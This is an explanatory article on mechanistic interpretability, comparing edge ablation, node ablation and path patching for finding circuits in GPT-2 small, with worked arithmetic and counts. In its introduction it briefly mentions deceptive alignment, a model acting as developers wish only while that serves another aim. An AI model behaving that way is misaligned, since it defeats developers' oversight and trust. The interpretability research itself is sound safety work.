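# Edge ablation in transformer circuit discovery, and how it differs from node ablation

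## Circuits and the transformer drawn as a graph

Edge ablation tests which connections inside a neural network matter to a given behavior. A researcher replaces the signal that one component sends to one other component and measures how much the output changes. Node ablation replaces a component's signal to every component that receives it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal parts compute its outputs, use both techniques to search for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough, or nearly enough, to reproduce one behavior.

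A much-studied example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. After the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and traced most of the model's performance on it to 26 of its 144 attention heads.

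Such work is often motivated by safety. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared it to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. They hoped it would explain known safety problems and perhaps help anticipate those of future models. Wang and colleagues expected that knowing a mechanism would make it easier to predict a model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs and to fix its errors. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that safety measures based on outward behavior are weak against deceptive alignment, in which a model acts as its developers wish only while that suits some other aim. They also warn that explaining a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over it.

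### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads followed by one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

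Attention heads move information from one token position to another. An MLP block works on each position separately, multiplying the vector there by a matrix, applying a nonlinear function, and multiplying the result by a second matrix. In the IOI prompt, only attention can bring the name "Mary" from near the start of the sentence to the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

What ties these components together is the residual stream, a running sum of vectors at each token position. It starts as the embedding. Every component takes the current sum as its input and adds its own output back in. If $h_0$ is the embedding, the stream after layer $\ell$ of GPT-2 small is

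$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\mathrm{MLP}_k + \sum_{r=1}^{12}\mathrm{Attn}_{k,r}\Big)$$

where $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ and $\mathrm{Attn}_{k,r}$ stand for the vectors that the MLP block and the $r$-th head of layer $k$ have written. The inner sum over heads is less obvious than it looks. Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as one unit, which stacks the results of its heads into a long vector and multiplies that by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that if one slices the matrix into a block for each head, the product equals the sum of twelve separate products. The heads of a layer therefore run in parallel and add to the stream independently, which is what entitles a researcher to treat each head as a component of its own.

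### From a running sum to separate inputs

A transformer appears to have a single channel because its components all read from and add to the same running sum, the residual stream. To identify a connection between two particular components, one has to separate that sum into the individual outputs that make it up.

Take a toy model with two layers, each containing one head and one MLP block. The second MLP block receives the vector $x + a_1 + m_1 + a_2$: the embedding, the first head's output, the first MLP block's output and the second head's output. But a function of a sum of four vectors is also a function of four vectors. One can write

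$$\mathrm{MLP}_2(x + a_1 + m_1 + a_2) = \mathrm{MLP}_2(x,\ a_1,\ m_1,\ a_2)$$

where the version on the right simply adds its arguments before doing anything else. The model computes exactly what it computed before. What has changed is the description, in which one input has become four, and a researcher can now alter $a_1$ on its way into this MLP block while leaving it untouched everywhere else. Each of the four inputs is an edge.

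The idea goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who observed that the linearity of the residual stream creates "virtual weights" between any two layers, equal to the product of the matrix with which the earlier layer writes and the matrix with which the later layer reads. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives the equations for a whole transformer under the name "residual rewrite". Its graph has a node for each attention head, each MLP block, the model's input (the embeddings) and its output, but none for the residual stream. If the stream had a node, most information passing between layers would go through it, and there would be no separate edge between an early head and a late one to cut.

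Before a component processes the sum of earlier outputs, it rescales that sum, a step known as layer normalization. Writing the input as a sum is still exact, because the rescaling happens inside the receiving component after the addition. However, changing one input alters the scale applied to all the others, so the effects of several inputs need not add up. Cutting individual edges also takes more memory. An ordinary program keeps only the running total, but Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) explain in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* that a program that cuts edges must keep a list of all earlier outputs and assemble a different sum for each receiver.

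### Query, key and value

An attention head needs more than one input from each earlier component, because it uses the residual stream in three ways. At each position $t$ the head computes a query vector $q_t$, and at each position $s$ up to and including $t$ it computes a key vector $k_s$ and a value vector $v_s$. The match between query and key sets a weight, and the head's output at position $t$ is a weighted mixture of values:

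$$A_{ts} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\big(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}\big), \qquad \mathrm{Attn}_t = W_O\sum_{s\le t}A_{ts}\,v_s$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is the matrix that maps the head's result back into the residual stream. The queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, and the values determine what information it takes from them.

An attention head's query, key and value all come from the same residual stream, through three different matrices. An earlier component can therefore influence the head by three routes. A signal entering through the query or the key changes the head's attention pattern, while a signal entering through the value changes the content that the head moves. In the IOI circuit, for example, Wang and colleagues found a group of late heads, the Name Mover Heads, which copy to the output whatever name they attend to.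 Another group, the S-Inhibition Heads, writes into the queries of the Name Movers and turns their attention away from the repeated name, John. A graph that showed only a connection between an S-Inhibition Head and a Name Mover Head would omit that the influence runs through the query, which is the part of the finding that explains how the mechanism works.

Li and Janson give every head three copies of each earlier output, one each for the query, key and value, and let a researcher ablate each copy separately. They define an edge as a triple $(A_j, A_i, z)$, where $A_j$ is the sender, $A_i$ is the receiver, and $z$ is the input slot, the position of the sender's output in the receiver's list of inputs. Three edges connect each earlier node to a head, and they differ only in $z$. An MLP block or the model's output has one slot for each earlier node, so the pair of nodes is enough to identify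 the edge.

### Counting the edges

The toy model with two layers has six nodes: the input, two heads, two MLP blocks and the output. The first head receives the input in three slots, which makes 3 edges. The first MLP block has 2 incoming edges, one from the input and one from the first head. The second head can receive from three earlier nodes in each of its three slots, which makes 9 edges. The second MLP block has 4 incoming edges and the output has 5. The total is 23 edges, almost four times the number of nodes.

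In GPT-2 small the same rules give the following.

| Edges | How the number arises | With query, key and value slots | One slot per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a head to a head in a later layer | 66 pairs of layers × 144 pairs of heads (× 3 slots) | 28,512 | 9,504 |
| Between a head and the input or an MLP block | 936 pairs that end in a head (× 3 slots) and 936 that end in an MLP block | 3,744 | 1,872 |
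| From the input or an MLP block to an MLP block | 1 + 2 + … + 12 | 78 | 78 |
| From any node to the output | one for each other node | 157 | 157 |
| Total | | 32,491 | 11,611 |

The first column of totals is the count that Li and Janson report. They print 156 as the number of nodes, but their own formula, twelve layers times thirteen components plus the input and the output, gives 158; 156 is the number of heads and MLP blocks alone. The 157 edges into the output confirm the larger figure. (Their formula for the edges entering an MLP block is also one too high. With 13 for the first layer's block, 26 for the second's and so on, the total comes out as printed.)

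Attention heads receive 31,320 of the 32,491 edges, or 96 percent. Most decisions in an edge-level search are therefore about which earlier signals each head needs, and in which slot.

The number of edges depends on how the researcher draws the graph, as the last column of the table shows. Without the distinction between query, key and value, the same model has 11,611 edges. If each attention layer also counts as one node, GPT-2 small has 26 nodes and 325 edges. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) list more detailed graphs, whose nodes are individual neurons or components split by token position. They require only that the connections be faithful to the model's computation, a condition that many different graphs meet.

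Conmy and colleagues give each head separate nodes for its query, key and value, and connect these to a node for the head's output. Li and Janson object that these three internal links are placeholders, because removing any one of them in effect ablates the whole head, so researchers cannot prune them independently. Counting them adds 432 edges to GPT-2 small but allows no new experiments. The disagreement is minor, but it shows why a statement such as "the circuit has one percent of the model's edges" should specify the graph. A hundred edges are 0.3 percent of the graph with separate query, key and value inputs and 0.9 percent of the graph without them.

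Edges give finer resolution than nodes, but their number grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Bhaskar and colleagues put the number of edges in CodeLlama-13B at 3.88 million. That model has 13 billion parameters, compared with 117 million in GPT-2 small.

### Two tasks and their corrupted prompts

A circuit is defined for a particular task, which in this literature means a set of prompts on which the model shows a regular pattern. Two tasks recur often, mainly because researchers had already worked out their circuits by hand.

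For IOI, Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Each sentence introduces two people and then mentions one of them again as the giver, so the correct completion is the other person's name. A simple procedure solves the task by finding all the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time.

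The second task, Greater-Than, comes from 2023 work by Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien. Conmy and colleagues give the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". Any number from 18 to 99 is a sensible continuation, and GPT-2 small favors those numbers. Researchers have since used both tasks on other models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), for example, applied them to Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved during training.

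Each clean prompt needs a corrupted partner, a similar prompt without the information the task depends on. For Greater-Than, researchers change the last two digits of the first year to 01, as in "The war lasted from 1501 to 15", which makes nearly any ending valid. GPT-2 small splits such a year into two tokens, so the clean and corrupted prompts differ at only one position. For IOI, Wang and colleagues use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical, but no name occurs twice and there is no single right answer.

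An ablation replaces the original values with values from the corrupted prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine as three passes through the model. The first processes the clean prompt and stores every component's output, and the second processes the corrupted prompt. The third is a mixed run, in which the researcher swaps chosen values from one run into the other and lets the rest of the computation proceed.

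The corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can detect. In one IOI pair from Li and Janson, the corrupted prompt replaces Alice and Bob with Charlie and David but still repeats the first name. A connection that only signals that the first name is repeated would have the same value in both runs. Replacing its value with the one from the corrupted run would change nothing, however heavily the model relied on it. If the corrupted prompt used three different names, the same replacement would reveal that reliance.

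### How close a circuit comes to the model

Researchers test a candidate circuit by running the model on a clean prompt while every edge outside the circuit carries a replacement value. The resulting prediction is the circuit's output. Faithfulness is how closely this output matches the full model's, and researchers measure it in two main ways.

The older way compares scores on the task. For IOI the usual score is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of $d$ means that the model considers the right name $e^d$ times as likely as the wrong one. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 according to Wang and colleagues, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. For Greater-Than the counterpart is the probability difference. When the first year ends in 32, the formula in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent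 Across Training and Scale* is

$$\sum_{y=33}^{99} p(y) - \sum_{y=00}^{32} p(y)$$

that is, the probability on valid endings minus the probability on invalid ones. Bhaskar and colleagues use a slight variant which leaves the starting year out of both sums. On either task, a circuit counts as faithful by this standard if its score is close to the full model's.

The other way compares the whole predicted distribution over next tokens. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's distribution $P$ and the circuit's distribution $Q$ is

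$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two agree on every token and positive otherwise. A made-up case shows how the measures can part company. Suppose that the vocabulary held only two names, and that two candidate circuits gave these probabilities:

| | Mary | John | Logit difference | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 0 |
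| Circuit A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Circuit B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.14 |

Circuit A can no longer tell the names apart, so it scores worse on both measures. Circuit B does better at the task than the full model. A search that rewarded a high logit difference would therefore rank Circuit B above the full model, while KL divergence penalizes its overconfidence.

This also happens in real models. GPT-2 small contains Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the loss when the model is wrong. Removing these heads raises the task score, even though they are part of what the model does. When Conmy and colleagues searched for the IOI circuit by optimizing logit difference, they failed to recover these heads. With KL divergence they did recover them, but only at settings that kept many edges. In one run of an early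 version of their method, the subgraph's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. They concluded that KL divergence was the least flawed measure they had tried. It also doesn't require a list of right and wrong answers, so it applies to any next-token prediction.

KL divergence also has an advantage when scores are averaged over prompts. Logit differences that are too high on some prompts and too low on others can cancel, giving an unfaithful circuit a nearly perfect mean. KL divergence is never negative, so its values cannot cancel. An average can still hide a small group of prompts on which the circuit fails badly, a weakness of aggregate scores that Bayat Makou and colleagues note in their literature review.

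### Circuit discovery as a choice of edges

With a graph, a task and a measure in place, the search for a circuit becomes an optimization problem. Li and Janson write it as

$$\tilde E^{*} = \arg\min_{\tilde E\,\subseteq\, E}\Big[\ \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal D}\ \mathcal L\big(\mathcal M^{\tilde E}(X),\,\mathcal M(X)\big) + \mathcal R(\tilde E)\ \Big]$$

$E$ is the set of all edges in the model, and a candidate circuit $\tilde E$ is any subset of $E$. $X$ is a prompt from the task distribution $\mathcal D$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such prompts. $\mathcal M(X)$ is the full model's prediction, and $\mathcal M^{\tilde E}(X)$ is the prediction after ablating every edge outside $\tilde E$. The loss $\mathcal L$ measures the gap between the two predictions, here with KL divergence. $\mathcal R$ is a penalty that grows with circuit size.

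Without the penalty, the full model would always be an optimal answer, because its loss is zero and no circuit can do better. The simplest penalty is $\lambda|\tilde E|$, which adds a fixed amount $\lambda$ for each edge. An edge should then stay in the circuit if removing it would raise the average loss by more than $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ yields a smaller but less faithful circuit, and the mathematics does not determine which value is right.

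Li and Janson add a second charge that depends on nodes, because they also want the circuit to pass through few components:

$$\mathcal R(\tilde E) = \lambda|\tilde E| + \gamma\lambda\sum_{A}\tfrac12|\mathcal E_A|\tanh\!\Big(2\,\frac{|\mathcal E_A\cap\tilde E|}{|\mathcal E_A|}\Big)$$

$\mathcal E_A$ is the set of edges that touch node $A$, so the fraction is the share of those edges that the circuit keeps. The function tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off. Keeping the first edge at a node therefore adds an extra penalty of about $\gamma\lambda$, which is half the basic penalty per edge at Li and Janson's usual setting of $\gamma = 0.5$. This extra penalty is more than 90% smaller by the time the circuit has nearly all the node's edges. The search therefore tends to remove nodes that have only one edge left. Whether that is desirable is a matter of taste, and they concede that earlier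 work offers little guidance on whether a compact, densely connected circuit is easier to understand than a larger, more sparsely connected one.

Bhaskar and colleagues state the same problem with a limit on the number of edges. They minimize the KL divergence subject to $1 - |\mathcal C|/|\mathcal G| \ge c$, where $|\mathcal C|$ and $|\mathcal G|$ are the numbers of edges in the circuit and the model. For the graph with 32,491 edges, a required sparsity of $c = 0.99$ limits the circuit to 324 edges.

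In either form, the result depends on the graph, the method of selecting edges and the measure of faithfulness. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn of this, and they use "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance. Testing every candidate is infeasible because a set of 32,491 edges has $2^{32{,}491}$ subsets, a number with 9,781 digits. Practical methods examine only a tiny fraction of them.

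## What changes when a node, an edge or a path is removed

Node ablation and edge ablation differ in one step of a model run, and that difference can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a component matters at all. Arithmetic is enough to show this, without testing a trained network.

### The two definitions

Li and Janson define both operations as changes to an ordinary run. The nodes are $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, ordered so that each node comes after the nodes it takes input from. $A_0$ is the model's input and $A_n$ is its output. An ordinary run on a prompt $x$ computes the nodes in this order, so all the inputs to $A_i$ are available when $A_i$ is computed.

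To ablate the node $A_j$ with a replacement value $a$, the program

1. computes $A_0, \dots, A_{j-1}$ as usual;
2. sets the output of $A_j$ to $a$, whatever it would have been;
3. computes every later node in order, from its inputs as they now stand, and returns $A_n$.

To ablate the edge $(A_j, A_i, z)$, which delivers the output of $A_j$ to slot $z$ of $A_i$, the program

1. computes $A_0, \dots, A_{i-1}$ as usual, including $A_j$;
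2. computes $A_i$ with $a$ in slot $z$ and the ordinary values in all its other slots;
3. computes every later node in order, from its inputs as they now stand, and returns $A_n$.

If $G_k$ is the node that fills slot $k$ of $A_i$, step 2 for an edge reads

$$A_i(x) = A_i\big(G_1(x),\dots,G_{z-1}(x),\ a,\ G_{z+1}(x),\dots,G_m(x)\big)$$

In both edge and node ablation, a change in the output of $A_i$ spreads to every component that reads it, and from there through the rest of the model. Edge ablation leaves the other edges from $A_j$ intact, so they still carry its original output. For example, cutting the edge from a first-layer head of GPT-2 small to the last MLP block can change only that block and the model's output, whereas ablating the head can change 132 later heads, all twelve MLP blocks and the output.

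Barez and colleagues write the effect of cutting the edge from component $i$ to component $j$ as

$$s_{ij}(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[e_{ij}\leftarrow \tilde h]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde h$ is the replacement value and $M$ is a score such as the logit difference. The formula for a node is the same, with the node's output in place of the edge. A positive effect means that the ablation lowered the score.

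### How a program makes the cut

Since each receiver in a real transformer reads a single sum, the program has to take the sender's share out of that sum and put the replacement in. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, give the rule as it appears in code:

$$\text{patched input}_i = \text{input}_i - \text{output}_j + \text{replacement}_j$$

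Mamba is a recurrent network without attention, but its layers add to a residual stream as a transformer's do, and the same rule works for both.

To ablate a single edge, the program has to do this subtraction on a separate copy of the sum that only the receiver reads. If it edited the residual stream itself, every later component would also read the edited version, and the experiment would cut all of the sender's edges from that point on. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso therefore copy the receiver's input before editing it.

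The program also has to subtract the sender's output in the current run, which may differ from its output on the untouched prompt. Suppose the receiver's input is 10, the sender currently contributes 3 of that, and the replacement is 1. The patched input should be 10 − 3 + 1 = 8. If an earlier ablation had lowered the sender's output from 5 to 3 and the program subtracted the stored 5, the patched input would be 6. The sender's contribution would then be −1, a value it never produced.

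The rule extends to any number of edges. For each receiver $i$, let $m_{ji}$ be 1 if the researcher ablates the edge from $j$ and 0 if they keep it. Then

$$\text{patched input}_i = \text{input}_i + \sum_{j} m_{ji}\,\big(\text{replacement}_j - \text{output}_j\big)$$

with one such list of ones and zeros for each of an attention head's query, key and value inputs. *How To Do Patching Fast*, a post that introduced the software library AutoCircuit, stores all the replacement values in one array and all the current outputs in another, so that a graphics processor can handle the whole sum at once. One run collects the replacements and a second applies them, whether the researcher cuts one edge or thirty thousand.

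### What the remaining edges carry

When many edges are ablated together, a retained edge carries whatever its sender outputs in the modified run, so keeping an edge does not preserve its normal signal. In the IOI circuit, a researcher might keep the edge from an S-Inhibition Head into the query of a Name Mover Head but cut the edges that carry information about which name occurs twice to the S-Inhibition Head. The retained edge would still connect the two heads, but it would no longer carry that information.

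In one common setup, all replacement values come from a single run on a corrupted prompt. A retained edge can then contribute only if a chain of retained edges connects it to the model's input. If the circuit keeps an edge out of a node but no edges into that node, every input to the node has its corrupted value, so its output does too. The retained edge carries the same value as it would if ablated, and cutting it changes nothing. The same argument can be repeated node by node. A researcher can therefore delete all edges without such a chain before counting the size of the circuit. The rule fails when the replacements are averages, because a nonlinear component that receives average inputs does not generally return its average output.

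The prompt the model runs on also matters. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compare two tests of a circuit that appear symmetric. The usual test runs the model on the clean prompt and puts corrupted values outside the circuit. The other runs the model on the corrupted prompt and puts clean values into the circuit. In the corrupted run, a receiver that gets a clean value uses it to compute a new output and sends that output along all of its outgoing edges, including those outside the circuit, so only the test on the clean prompt confines the clean signal to the chosen edges.

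### Cutting all of a node's outgoing edges

Li and Janson observe that ablating every edge out of a node is equivalent to ablating the node if all the edges receive the same replacement value. The equivalence follows from comparing two runs on the same prompt. In the node run, the program sets the output of $A_j$ to $a$. In the edge run, $A_j$ computes its ordinary output, but the program puts $a$ into every slot that would have received that output.

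The nodes before $A_j$ do not depend on it, so they have the same values in both runs. Now take any node after $A_j$, and suppose that all the nodes before it, apart from $A_j$, have the same values in both runs. If one of its slots reads from $A_j$, that slot holds $a$ in the node run because $A_j$ now outputs $a$, and in the edge run because the researcher has cut that edge. If a slot reads from any other node, it holds the same value in both runs by assumption. The node therefore has the same inputs in both runs and computes the same output. Repeating this argument for each later node in order shows that the model's output is also the same. The only node whose value differs is $A_j$, and in the edge run no other node reads that value.

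Node ablation is thus the all-or-nothing case of edge ablation. How much this lumps together depends on the layer. With separate query, key and value slots, a head in layer $\ell$ of GPT-2 small, counting from 1, has

$$36\,(12-\ell) + (13-\ell) + 1$$

outgoing edges: 36 to the twelve heads of each later layer, one to each MLP block from its own layer onward, and one to the output. A first-layer head has 396 + 12 + 1 = 409. Node ablation changes all of these together, whereas edge ablation allows $2^{409}$ different selections. A head in the sixth layer has 224 outgoing edges, and one in the last layer has only two, to the final MLP block and to the output. The choice between the methods matters most for early components.

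The equivalence requires a shared value. If each edge had its own constant, different readers could receive different values from the same sender, which no single output from the sender could reproduce. Li and Janson considered learning a separate constant for each edge. These constants would contain no information about the prompt, but there would be far more of them to fit, and Li and Janson suspected that the extra freedom might let the ablated model compute more. They chose one constant per node, which also preserves the equivalence.

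### A network with three nodes

A small example shows how much the methods' results can differ. Node $A$ outputs 2. Node $B$ reads $A$ and outputs $\max(0, A-1)$, which is 1. The output node reads both $A$ and $B$, and ablation replaces values with zero. The table gives the results for three output functions.

| Intervention | $A$ as read by $B$ | $A$ as read by the output | $B$ | $3B - 1.5A$ | $\max(0,\,A+3B-3)$ | $\max(A/2,\,B)$ |
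|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Ablate node $A$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut $A \to B$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cut $A \to$ output | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

With the output function $3B - 1.5A$, $A$ contributes +3 through $B$ and −3 directly, so the output is 0 both before and after node $A$ is ablated. Cutting only the edge $A \to B$ changes the output to −3, and cutting only the direct edge changes it to +3. A researcher who screened components by node ablation would discard $A$ without testing its edges.

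The example depends on exact cancellation, which happens only when $A$ is 2. If another prompt made $A$ equal to 4, $B$ would be 3 and the output would be 9 − 6 = 3, so ablating the node would lower the output by 3. Averaging the effect's size over varied prompts would usually detect a node like this. Partial cancellation is the more realistic problem, and it makes a component look weaker than its individual connections are.

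Miller and colleagues point out that two nodes can each be important while the edge between them is not. A method that ranks nodes and then keeps every edge between the high-ranking ones can therefore include edges that the task doesn't need.

### Why edge effects need not add up

For the output $3B - 1.5A$, the effects of cutting the two edges separately add up to the effect of cutting both, because the output is a weighted sum and each edge affects a different term. With a nonlinear output, the separate effects can add up to more or less than the effect of cutting both.

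If a node computes $\max(0, A+3B-3)$ from signals $A=2$ and $B=1$, its output is 2. It needs both signals to exceed its threshold, so cutting either edge, which sets that signal to 0, lowers the output by 2, and so does cutting both. The separate effects therefore sum to twice the joint effect. If the node instead computes $\max(A/2, B)$, either signal is enough. Cutting one edge leaves the output at 1, but cutting both lowers it to 0, so the separate effects sum to zero while the joint effect is 1. The measured importance of an edge thus depends on which other edges are intact, and testing one edge at a time cannot detect the redundancy in the second example.

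Attention produces such interactions even without a threshold, because it multiplies queries by keys. Suppose a query and a key are single numbers, both equal to 2, and the same sender contributes 1 to each. The attention score is their product, 4. Setting the sender's contribution to zero in the query alone lowers the score to 1 × 2 = 2, and setting it to zero in the key alone has the same effect. Setting both contributions to zero lowers the score to 1. The two cuts together therefore lower the score by 3, which is less than the sum of their separate effects, 4. The softmax that follows adds another nonlinearity.

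In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP blocks. They studied two of its induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. They replaced selected inputs to these heads with values from another text and recorded how much the loss on each token changed. On their scale, 100 percent means the loss matches the original model's on every token, and 0 percent means the result is as inaccurate as when everything that passes through the two heads is replaced.

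Removing the first-layer heads' contributions to the value inputs left a score of 64 percent, and removing them from the query inputs left 49 percent. Removing everything from the key inputs except the output of one first-layer head, which attends to the previous token, left 53 percent. These losses of 36, 51 and 47 points sum to 134, but making all three changes at once lowered the score by only 72 points, so the effects overlap heavily even in a two-layer model.

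### When later components respond to the damage

Node ablation also changes the inputs of components that would otherwise not have been involved, and their response can hide the damage. Wang and colleagues found this in the IOI circuit. By measuring direct effects on the output, they identified three Name Mover Heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). Ablating all three as nodes reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent, although the researchers had expected the model to fail.

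Other heads had changed their behavior. Eight of them, which Wang and colleagues named Backup Name Mover Heads, now had the largest direct effects among the heads outside the groups already identified. The Negative Name Mover Heads, which normally lower the score of the correct name, lowered it less, and one began to raise it. Wang and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that dropout was the cause. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, which makes the network more robust to missing parts.

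Cutting only the edges from the Name Mover Heads to the output would not cause other heads to compensate. Nothing comes after the output node, so every other head would receive its usual inputs and behave as before. The cut would therefore measure what the Name Mover Heads normally contribute directly, while node ablation measures the loss that remains after any compensation. Both measurements are valid, but a small effect from node ablation does not show that a component was inactive in the normal run.

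### Layer normalization

Layer normalization is another reason why edge effects need not add up, and a small calculation shows how large the distortion can be. Li and Janson give a simplified form that divides a vector by its length:

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert_2}$$

(GPT-2's version also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and then applies a learned linear map.) Suppose that a receiver's input is the sum of $u = (3, 0)$ from one sender and $v = (0, 4)$ from another. The sum $(3, 4)$ has length 5, so dividing by the length gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. If a researcher cuts the edge that carries $v$ and replaces $v$ with zero, the sum becomes $(3, 0)$, which has length 3, and the division gives $(1, 0)$. The contribution of $u$ has risen from 0.6 to 1.0, although $u$ itself has not changed. Any change in the output therefore combines the effect of removing $v$ with the effect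 of scaling up $u$.

The size of this side effect depends on how much of the sum the researcher removes. If 100 senders have outputs of length 1 at right angles to one another, their sum has length 10. Setting one output to zero reduces the length to about 9.95, so the others reach the receiver about 0.5 percent stronger. Setting 99 to zero reduces the length to 1, so the remaining output reaches the receiver ten times as strong as before. Rescaling is therefore minor when a researcher tests a single edge, but it can be severe when they test a sparse circuit by zeroing everything else. Replacement values that keep the sum close to its usual length avoid most of this rescaling.

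The subtraction rule remains exact in GPT-2, which normalizes only the copy of the residual stream that each component reads. When a reader of *How To Do Patching Fast* asked whether the shortcut would still work with a normalization step between layers, the answer was that it would not. The original 2017 transformer normalizes the stream itself after each addition. The stream there is not a plain sum of earlier outputs, so subtracting one of them does not remove its contribution.

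One way to avoid the interaction is to hold the scale fixed. Barez and colleagues describe Circuit Tracer, a 2025 method that analyzes a more interpretable substitute for the original model. When it calculates the influence of one unit on another, it keeps the attention patterns and normalization factors at their original values. The remaining influences are linear and can be added up, but the calculation leaves out any influence that works by changing attention or scale. Edge ablation as Li and Janson define it includes those influences, but its effects can't be added up in the same way.

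### Routes that a single cut leaves open

Cutting the edge from $A$ to $C$ blocks only the direct connection. If $A$ also feeds $B$, and $B$ feeds $C$, information about $A$ still reaches $C$. In the three-node network with output $3B - 1.5A$, cutting the direct edge from $A$ leaves an output of 3, all of which depends on $A$ through $B$.

The number of such routes grows quickly with depth. The earlier two-layer toy model has 23 edges but 64 paths from input to output. Each layer multiplies the number of paths by eight, because a signal has four options at the head (skip it or enter through one of three slots) and two at the MLP block (skip it or pass through it). The first head lies on 48 of the 64 paths, and its outgoing edges divide them as follows.

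| Edge out of the first head | Paths that use it |
|---|---|
| To the first MLP block | 24 |
| To the second head (three edges) | 18 |
| To the second MLP block | 3 |
| To the output | 3 |

Ablating the head disturbs all 48 paths through it, while cutting its edge to the output disturbs three and leaves 45 through which the head can still influence the prediction. If cutting the edge has no effect, the researcher learns that the direct connection is dispensable while everything else is intact, but does not learn how much the head influences the prediction in total.

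Edge ablation can also be too broad. Cutting the edge from the first head to the first MLP block changes the block's output for every later component that receives it, so the cut disturbs 24 paths. Testing whether the first head influences the second head's query through that block requires a more selective experiment.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues designed path patching to separate a head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads. They choose a sender head $h$ and a set of receivers $R$, which may be the queries, keys or values of later heads, or the final state of the residual stream. The procedure uses a clean prompt and a corrupted one, and runs the model four times:

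1. A run on the corrupted prompt stores the output of every head.
2. A run on the clean prompt does the same.
3. Another run on the clean prompt sets $h$ to its corrupted output and freezes every other head at its clean output. The MLP blocks and layer normalizations are free to respond. The program records the value that each receiver would now have.
4. A last run on the clean prompt puts the recorded values into the receivers and computes everything after them normally. The change in logit difference is the effect of the path from $h$ to $R$.

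Wang and colleagues averaged this effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Freezing the other attention heads blocks any route $h \to p \to R$ in which $p$ is one of those heads. Routes through MLPs stay open, so the "direct" path includes them.

They made this choice because they were studying the heads and because IOI mainly involves moving a name from one position to another. Their tests give the choice mixed support. The model still performed well when they ablated any single MLP block after the first, but it could not do the task when they ablated all of those blocks together. The later blocks therefore matter jointly, and path patching counts their response to a head as part of that head's effect.

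Path patching and edge ablation can therefore give different answers about the same pair of components. In the earlier example, where the output is $3B - 1.5A$, suppose $A$ is an attention head whose corrupted value is zero. If $B$ is also a head, path patching from $A$ to the output freezes $B$ at 1 and gives 3, the same as cutting the edge. If $B$ is an MLP block, it falls to 0 in response to the change, so path patching gives 0. The two results differ only because $B$ is labelled differently, since the network's arithmetic is identical in both cases.

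This is also why path patching needs an extra run. Cutting a single edge changes the receiver's input by exactly the difference between the sender's replacement output and its current output. When MLP blocks count as part of the connection, their changed outputs also reach the receiver, and the program has to run the blocks to compute those outputs. *How To Do Patching Fast* identifies this as the case where the subtraction shortcut fails.

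A further difference appears when one receiver feeds another. Wang and colleagues illustrate their procedure with head 0.1 as the sender and heads 2.0 and 3.1 as the receivers. The third run freezes head 2.0, so the value recorded for head 3.1 does not reflect any change in head 2.0. The last run then inserts that value. Cutting the edges from head 0.1 to both receivers would instead let the changed output of head 2.0 flow into head 3.1.

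Readers cannot tell from a method's name alone which experiment a paper performed. Barez and colleagues use "path patching" to mean replacing a single edge, which *How To Do Patching Fast* calls edge patching. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use "path patching" for a more general method.

### A separate copy of the input for every path

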